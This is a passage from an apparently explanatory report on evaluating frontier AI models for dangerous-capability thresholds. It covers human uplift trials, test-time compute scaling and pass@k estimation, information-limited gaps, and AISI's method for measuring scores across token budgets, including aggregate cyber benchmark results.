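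Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown a problem they didn't know how to describe.

### Why both results can hold

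The two trials disagree less than they seem to. One interval ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63, but the first is for a ratio of success rates on physical tasks and the second is for a ratio of odds on computer tasks.

Participants can fail in more ways when a task involves physical work. Someone at a computer can submit a model's correct answer without understanding it, but someone in a laboratory also has to carry out the procedure. Mistakes also waste more time in a laboratory, where a contaminated culture can set the work back several days.

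The scoring also makes a large difference. Suppose a person has to answer three questions in a row correctly, with the per-question accuracies from the computer trial. The chance of success is about 0.01% without the model, at 5% per question, and about 0.5% with it, at 17%. The model multiplies the chance of success by 39, but among 77 people with the model, the expected number of successes is 0.4. A trial that counted only complete successes would most likely record zero in both groups, even though marking each question would show a large effect.

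The models' advice was also better on some tasks than others. Participants in the computer trial did well at designing DNA fragments, while those in the laboratory often got wrong advice about a related task. The computer trial's task was done entirely on screen, and its participants could write and run code to check a design. Laboratory participants used a chatbot and needed to know which sequence to give it, what to ask for and when to doubt the answer.

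Deference therefore helps when the model is right more often than the user, but a novice who follows wrong advice in a laboratory loses time and materials. A trial on a task the model handles well would find more uplift than a trial of the same model on a task it handles badly.

Evaluators should choose a trial that measures the ability the threshold describes. The computer trial is strong evidence that models help novices answer difficult questions and complete the digital parts of a project. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether that help leads to a physical result, though it had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect.

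### Newer models and trained scientists

By early November 2026, nobody had published a laboratory uplift trial that used 2026 models, or one that tested trained scientists with any model. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from novices using models that are now more than a year old.

Some trials have tested trained scientists on written work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reports that participants with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with the model as with only the internet. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 2026 trial with 33 participants. Biologists with models earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

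Scientists could gain more from the model than novices because they recognise bad advice and know what to ask, or less because they already succeed at many tasks without help. A laboratory trial would need tasks hard enough that most scientists fail without help, and scientists' time is expensive.

Human trials will always lag behind the models. The laboratory sessions ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest meanwhile predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials, but so far too few comparable trials exist to fit one reliably. Benchmark scores also predicted uplift poorly in this case, since models were already outscoring experts on virology questions when the laboratory trial began.

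In the meantime, an evaluator can take the questions that stuck novices asked in old transcripts, put them to a new model and have specialists mark the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the models used in the trial. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Better advice removes one cause of the 2025 failures, but only another laboratory trial can show how many of those novices would now succeed.

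## Which gaps extra computation can close

To judge whether a longer run would help a model that has failed a test, an evaluator needs to know how the model uses the extra compute.

### What happens in a longer run

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to use extra compute: extending one chain of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and choosing among them, and searching over partial answers. They warn that results become hard to compare when researchers treat all three as a single "budget", because the methods require different amounts of compute and fail in different ways. Many systems also use tools, and most combine several methods.

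In extended reasoning, the model writes a longer chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written down. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model do this by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. The drawback is that the model follows a single line of work, so if it misreads the question at the start, only its later reasoning can correct the mistake.

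Repeated sampling avoids that problem. Randomness in the model's word choice makes the attempts differ, so an early misunderstanding spoils only one of them.

Search guided by a verifier keeps the good parts of unfinished attempts. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code works. Suppose a model has to write ten functions, each with its own unit test, and gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right in one attempt is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, so it would need about 380 complete attempts for a 90% chance of a fully correct program. If it can test each function as it goes and rewrite a faulty one, with up to five tries per function, it also has a 90% chance of success but writes only about 16 functions on average, fewer than in two complete attempts.

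The search works because the tests are reliable and can be applied to unfinished work. With poor tests, it may abandon a good partial answer and use the remaining compute on a bad one.

Tools can do work that models do badly, such as long calculations, and can bring in outside information, such as a web page, a database entry or an experimental result. In the other three methods, any new information about the answer has to come from the verifier.

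### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 2%, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@100) is 87%. When p is small, a model needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3/p for a 95% chance.

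This formula applies to one task, and using it on a whole test can give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt is still 2%, but the results of repeated attempts are very different:

| Attempts per task | Every task at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
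| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

An evaluator who stopped at ten attempts could hardly tell the two models apart. They would need more attempts to see that one model cannot do half the tasks at all.

The correct method is to work out pass@k for each task and then average the results, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does. Evaluators don't know p, so they make n attempts at a task, count the c successes, and estimate

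pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, for example, there are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting p = 20% into the simple formula would give 67%, which is too low on average because the formula curves.

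The same paper warns that further training can raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering it over many. For example, a model might solve each of two tasks 10% of the time before training, then solve one 60% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 would rise from 10% to 30%, but its pass@100 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%. A better score on a single attempt therefore doesn't show that a model will do better with a large budget.

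*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, coverage would have reached about 86%. The much lower figure shows that the model's successes were concentrated in a small share of the problems.

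The contrast was even sharper for Pythia, an older family of small models. One Pythia model raised its coverage of a mathematics test from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts, but all eight Pythia models still scored zero on the programming problems after 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. The result does not prove that p was exactly zero, since a one-in-a-million chance would probably have produced no successes either, but the difference matters little for anyone with a realistic budget.

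### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one did. A person who can't tell which answers are right isn't much better off with 100 different answers, 98 of them wrong, than with one.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. On the mathematics test, Brown and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. To choose one answer per problem without the answer key, they tried majority voting and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so they selected almost none of the additional correct answers.

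Coding was different because unit tests could show whether a program was correct. With 250 attempts per problem, a DeepSeek model's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 15.9% to 56%, and running the tests showed which fixes worked.

Unit tests can also be wrong, however. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why false positives (wrong answers that pass) are worse than false negatives (right answers that fail). The model can recover from a false negative by generating more answers until a correct one passes, but a false positive ends the run with a wrong answer.

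Suppose again that p is 2%, and that the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 95% of the time. Harder tasks need a better checker, because they produce more wrong answers for each right one.

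Reward models can also perform worse as the number of attempts grows, because ranking more answers makes it more likely that the top one is an answer they overrate. Hariri and colleagues also note that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. Two years after Brown and colleagues' experiments, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) still describes voting and reward models as levelling off well below coverage. It also cites a rule for dividing compute between writing solutions and checking them, under which a hundredfold increase should go towards about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks.

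### Two kinds of gap

If the Llama model had failed because it had never seen the relevant mathematics, a better checker would not have helped it much. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, precisely distinguish compute-limited gaps, where the model has enough information about the answer but has not fully used it, from information-limited gaps, where the available information is too weak to determine the answer. Extra compute by itself can close only compute-limited gaps.

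The argument begins with "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from general patterns. A question about such a fact has a fixed list of equally likely answers, and the answers to other questions give no clue to which one is correct.

One bit is the information needed to halve a list of equally likely answers, so narrowing 1,000 answers down to one takes about ten bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that knowing Y gives about X.

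Let c be the question, A the right answer, p̂ the trained model, T the full record of everything the model writes during the run, and R the final answer. The theorem is

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The final answer cannot contain more information about the truth, A, than the record of the run, and the record cannot contain more than the trained model did at the start. Training puts some information about A into the model. During the run, the method chooses each prompt using only the question and the earlier outputs, and the model generates each new output from its weights. The run's only source of information about A is therefore the model, and processing that information cannot add to it. The theorem covers long reasoning, majority voting and any mixture of the two, at any token budget.

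Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. With m equally likely answers,

accuracy ≤ (I(A; p̂ | c) + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,000 possible answers and one bit of information in the model, accuracy cannot exceed (1 + 1)/9.97, or about 20%. Reaching 90% accuracy would require at least 8 bits.

The formula gives an upper bound, not a forecast. With no information, it still gives 10%, although guessing among 1,000 answers succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Evaluators also can't use it to determine which kind of gap a real model has, because nobody knows how to measure I(A; p̂ | c) for a particular question.

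Extra compute can also make an information-limited model worse, if a longer run makes it answer more often. In the one-bit example, a model that answers half the questions must give false answers to at least 30% of all the questions. If it answers every question, that minimum rises to 80%.

### Fourteen models without a search tool

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. Two sets mostly asked for single facts. The third, FRAMES, required the model to combine several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Pablo Picasso died. To increase computation, the researchers raised the reasoning setting or the token budget, or added "Wait", depending on the model. They told most of the models to answer only if sure.

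Most models' accuracy did not rise consistently with extra computation. When OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its scores on all three sets barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which had been running out of tokens before they finished reasoning, showed the clearest gains. Their accuracy on one set rose by more than 6 points as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped rising.

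False answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the increase was 25 points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, the model answered at low effort that it didn't know when a computer scientist had received an award. At high effort, it suggested 2005, claimed to remember seeing this on an official list, and gave 2005 as its answer, although the correct year was 1993.

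A few models gave fewer false answers when they reasoned longer, mainly because they declined more questions. Voting across 15 samples instead of using one also reduced false answers for every model tested, but accuracy mostly stayed the same.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure, tangled facts, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because the two conditions differed only in access to information.

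However, this is a single comparison with one fairly small model. The closed-book runs were also short by current standards, using thousands of tokens where McFadyen and colleagues allowed millions. The theorem holds at any length, but a flat curve over this range is only weak evidence that a particular question is information-limited. A model may have the information but be unable to reach it with a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

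### Facts a model has but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to complete the text or answer a question about what came next, with reasoning switched off. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions, two of them in reverse. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show and, in reverse, which band played its first show at that venue.

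The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those it had not stored.

The gap between what the model had stored and what it could recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular pages. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from unpopular pages. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

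In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that seem to need none. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. The filler contained no facts, so the gain must have come from the additional processing. Lengthening the filler stopped helping at around 2,000 tokens, and accuracy fell as the researchers extended it to 16,000.

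The rest of the benefit came mostly from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. For example, it misidentified the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but found the right one when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. False facts in the reasoning can also mislead a model. Final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

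These findings are consistent with the theorem, because the information was already in the model. They also fit Zhao and colleagues' results better than it first appears. In that team's comparison, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of one set correctly with almost no reasoning and 41.4% with an average of 477 tokens, and reasoning for longer had little further effect. A short period of reasoning seems to recover most of what a model can recall, and a hundredfold increase after that adds much less. However, models may not yet reason about facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to "think step-by-step" raised its recall on two sets of questions by just over 1%.

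The evidence comes from general knowledge, and how far it applies to science is less clear. Model developers deliberately train on Wikipedia, but a practical detail of a laboratory method may appear in only one paper, or nowhere. Any model would be limited by missing information on the practical tips that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, which scientists use without knowing that they matter.

### Why arbitrary facts are a worst case

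Most expert questions, unlike a stranger's birthday, have answers that a model may be able to reason out from other things it knows. In the bronze bell example, a model that knows how metals shrink may be able to work out why a thick casting cracked as it cooled, even if it has never read about that kind of bell. But the year an obscure foundry cast a particular bell is an arbitrary fact, and a model that has never come across it can only guess.

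Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and write such an answer as A = f(c, K), where K is background knowledge and f is the reasoning that applies it to the question. More compute can help with f if the model has K, but it can't supply any part of K that is missing. The question about the Pink Floyd album needs two dates and one step of reasoning. GPT-5's accuracy on that question set rose from 14.6% to 64.9% when the researchers turned reasoning on.

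Assuming that all answers are equally likely also understates how often a model can guess correctly. If nine out of ten foundries used the same alloy, a model that always names that alloy will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the particular foundry.

The theorem's most important limit is that it applies only to a model working alone. When a run can consult an outside source, such as a search engine or a verifier, the ceiling becomes the information in the model and the source together. For example, a model with no information about which of 1,000 possible answers is correct could still be certain to find it by checking each one with a perfect verifier.

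Real attackers can use search engines, scientific papers and manuals, so a closed-book test understates what they could get from a model. The theorem is still useful for finding out why a model failed, but a threshold decision needs tests in which the model can use the sources available to the people the threshold describes.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

A longer run can also make a model worse at something it could already do. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect, which they call inverse scaling. In one task, the model is given two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning and 85–90% of the time with it. The model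 would consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. This problem largely disappeared when the researchers included examples of other students with their grades.

The results varied by model and by method of measurement. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task with five irrelevant statements fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers directly asked it to reason for longer, so part of the drop may have occurred because R1 writes more when it is already going wrong. OpenAI's o3 sometimes improved with longer reasoning on a version of the task that used computer code. Claude Opus 4's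 score on logic puzzles rose, fell and then partly recovered as the researchers asked for more reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high at every length.

Later work suggests that milder forms of the problem are common. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) measured six models on four groups of benchmarks by asking for an answer at different points in their reasoning. Accuracy at the end was between 5.64 and 13.40 percentage points below its peak. Most later steps had no effect, and the rest were harmful more often than the earlier ones. A user would struggle to recover all the lost accuracy by stopping the reasoning sooner, because the best stopping point varied even between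 attempts at the same question.

Researchers disagree about why models fail at long chains of reasoning. One explanation, described in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), is that each step brings a chance of error, and the errors build up. The paper instead attributes the failures to the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier text, and argues that beyond a certain length the model should hand the work to a tool. Some wrong answers occur because a model keeps switching between ideas and abandons a good one too early.

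Whether extra computation helps also depends on the type of task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that larger compute budgets helped models answer questions about images when the questions required reasoning. When a model only had to see what was in the picture, extra reasoning usually brought no gain and sometimes led it to describe things that weren't there. A novice who sends a model a photograph of a failed experiment may need it both to see what the photograph shows and to reason about it.

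Training can remove inverse scaling, in which longer reasoning lowers a model's score. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model that got worse with longer reasoning until it was trained with rewards for the quality of its reasoning steps, after which longer reasoning improved its score. Evaluators should not count on inverse scaling to keep a model below a threshold, because the next version may not have it. Even with the current version, anyone can choose a shorter run. The relevant score is therefore the highest one across the compute budgets available to an attacker, which may not come from the largest budget.

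### A diagnosis in four questions

When a model fails a task, an evaluator can estimate whether a longer run would help by asking four questions in order.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it contains the information. To check, the evaluator can show the model the text that normally surrounds the fact and ask it to continue, as Calderon and colleagues did, or offer the right answer among several wrong ones. In their tests, models could often pick out a right answer that they couldn't produce. Either test is evidence that the model contains the information only if it scores well above chance.

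Extra computation may close a gap in knowledge if the model can retrieve the missing information, either by recalling it after some reasoning or by finding it with a search tool or in documents that the user could get. Evaluators can quickly check whether facts are the problem by pasting them into the prompt and repeating the test with the same token budget. If the model now succeeds, it was missing the facts or failing to recall them. If it still fails, it has trouble using them.

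If a reliable verifier can check a model's answers, repeated attempts and guided search can turn a small chance of success into a large one. The evaluator should measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, and should use a verifier that an attacker would also have, which rules out a benchmark's answer key.

**How quickly?** The number of attempts that matter is the number someone can check in the time the threshold allows.

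Suppose a model scores 20% on a written test about casting bells:

| Condition | 50,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 22% |
| With a search tool | 30% | 60% |
| With the relevant manual pages in the prompt | 65% | 70% |

An evaluator who reported only the first row would badly underestimate the model and might conclude that it had reached its limit. The second row shows that the model can find most of the facts if it has both a search tool and enough tokens, and the third shows that it can use the facts once it has them.

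The same diagnosis gives different results for different parts of the project:

| Task | In the model? | Retrievable? | Checkable? | How quickly? | Likely effect of 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the year of an unrecorded bell | No | No | Only by visiting it | Days | None |
| Find an alloy recipe in an online manual | Perhaps | Yes, by searching | Yes, against the manual | Seconds | Large with search, small without |
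| Write a program that calculates the bell's shape | Yes | Yes | Yes, with unit tests | Seconds | Large |
| Explain why a casting cracked | Mostly | Yes | By casting another bell | Days | Moderate, from better reasoning |

The last row shows why speed needs a separate question. If each casting takes four days, an amateur with eight weeks can test 14 of the model's suggestions. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 25%, and generating thousands more suggestions would not change that. But if the model uses the extra compute to read, calculate and compare possible causes, and this raises each suggestion's chance to 10%, the overall chance rises to 77%.

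## Measuring a model across compute budgets

The four questions above help an evaluator predict whether extra compute would raise a model's score. To find out by how much, the evaluator has to measure the model at several budgets and see where the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues described the most thorough published method in June 2026.

### How AISI ran its tests

The main experiment used Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench and three benchmarks that require a computer: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands). The researchers added earlier results from the set of 71 hacking exercises and from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

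The procedure for the main experiment has six steps:

1. Set a high token cap for each run. AISI allowed 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million for FrontierMath, HealthBench and TerminalBench, and 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The cyber tests had caps of 50 million for the exercises and 100 million for the network attack.
2. Replace the earlier parts of a long run with a summary.
3. Let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, a prompt invites it to refine the answer or try a different approach. If three or more answers in a row mean the same thing, the software ends the run.
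4. Test with and without feedback. Without feedback, the model learns only that the software has saved its answer. With feedback, it learns whether the answer was correct, and the run ends at the first fully correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it learns its score.
5. Run each task five times in each condition.
6. Record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score.

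One long run also shows what the model would have scored at any smaller budget, because the evaluator can check what it had achieved after, say, 1 million tokens. Scores for the smallest budgets are approximate, since a model told it had only 1 million tokens might work differently.

### The capability curve and the plateau rule

A capability curve plots the score against the budget. Let sᵢ be the best score in run i, and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the run first reached it. At a budget of t tokens, the run counts as sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t and as zero otherwise. The curve is the average over all N runs:

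S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four runs at casting-fault questions end in successes at 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens and one failure. The curve is at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later abandons the right answer. It therefore can't reveal inverse scaling, and an evaluator looking for that also has to score the last answer.

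To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts the gain from doubling compute into the gain from a tenfold increase. The curve counts as having plateaued if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase.

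Suppose a model scores 42% at 5 million tokens and 45% at its cap of 10 million. The last doubling added 3 points, so g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. That is ten times the limit for a flat curve, so the model has not reached its ceiling in this test. If the score had risen only from 44.8% to 45%, g would be about 0.7 and the curve would count as flat.

The researchers call the limit a descriptive convention. With 100 tasks and five runs each, a single run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. Each success adds 0.2 points, so one success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.7, and two give 1.3. AISI's FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, where one late success in 60 runs gives a g of 5.5. Evaluators should report the number of late successes along with the slope.

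Evaluators should also check why runs ended. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. On HealthBench, no run without feedback used up its budget, and raising the cap to 10 million tokens mostly gave the models tokens they didn't use. The models may have had nothing to add, or they might have continued if given a better reason, such as new sources to check. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback hit the cap.

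The level at which performance plateaus also matters. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest model tested levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at each cap with scores at an ordinary budget, meaning the upper end of what published tests usually allow. The gains below are averages across models, shown with their spread. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

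| Benchmark | Ordinary budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |

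TerminalBench looks almost flat in the fourth column because its budget grew by only 37%. Relative to that increase, its gain was one of the largest, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the spread in gains across models is nearly as large as the average gain. Some models probably gained very little and others more than 20 points, so the average is a poor predictor of any one model's gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

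Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they weren't. Someone who asks a model an expert question usually has no answer key, so their gain would be closer to 8.3 points. The 15.5-point gain is realistic only for tasks that come with a way to check answers.

All six models' HealthBench scores levelled off within the ordinary 16,000-token budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, which extra compute can't supply, or that the grader or scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

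AISI's summary of this work, the blog post *More compute, more capability*, gives figures that look quite different from the paper's. It reports that larger budgets raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on "maths and academic tasks". For software, most of the difference arises because the blog post starts from 1 million tokens, while the paper starts from 7.3 million and 16 million, after much of the improvement has already happened.

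The starting budget can't explain the 22% gain in the blog post, which is probably a relative increase. FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Humanity's Last Exam scores rose 11.9 points from 64,000 tokens upwards, so they can't have risen more than that from 1 million. The average of the two gains therefore can't reach 22 points. In relative terms, however, FrontierMath's 11.7-point rise to an average of 62.5% is about 23% of the starting score. Anyone quoting these results should give the starting budget and say whether the gain is in percentage points or per cent.

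### Cyber results by budget

The cyber tests show how much testing with a small budget can understate a model's abilities. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reported that larger budgets had rarely changed the results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

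AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

The later blog post gives the clearest example, The Last Ones, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

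Small budgets also distort time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI used a success rate of 80%. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold therefore depend on the budget used in testing.

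A low token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task, across 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks. Each doubling of human working time multiplied the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. At that rate, if a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, a 40-hour attack would need roughly 50 to 60 million.

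The formula is only a rough guide, since individual tasks varied widely. AISI's rule of thumb, that an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, implies that token use grows much faster with task length than the formula predicts. The formula is also based entirely on work that a model can check on a computer.

### Which answer counts

In AISI's curves, a run succeeds if any of its answers is correct, which can reward guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit of resubmitting. If a question has 20 plausible answers, a model that guesses 12 of them at random gets credit 60% of the time, but its user can't tell which of the 12 is correct. AISI removed the benchmark's multiple-choice questions for this reason, though some open-ended questions may also have few plausible answers.

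McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs on their first or last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, having a second model pick the best answer recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

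Evaluators should publish scores for both the last answer and the best answer. The last-answer score is a better estimate of what the model can do for someone who can't check its answers, while the best-answer score is better for someone who has a reliable test. The gap between the two scores shows how much being able to check answers helps.

Grading errors can also accumulate. AISI used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and checked its grades against those of two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones, so the published scores are probably slightly too low.

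On HealthBench, where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, the grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. Its scores were too high about as often as too low, and the researchers argue that the errors cancel out in the averages. They cancel less when a run keeps only the best of several scores, because that score is more likely to be one the grader set too high. With three equally good answers and independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 0.2 too high on average. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is probably smaller.

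An evaluator can also divide the budget between several shorter runs. At the cap, splitting the tokens between ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median, the rate rose from 50% to 78%. The gain on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro was under 3 points. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so they have the same weakness as crediting a single run for any of its answers.

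Whether it is better to spend a token budget on one long run or several short ones depends on the size of the budget. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse with it. A flat curve for long runs is therefore not enough to show that extra compute is useless, and evaluators should also plot a curve for repeated short runs.

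### Choosing a budget

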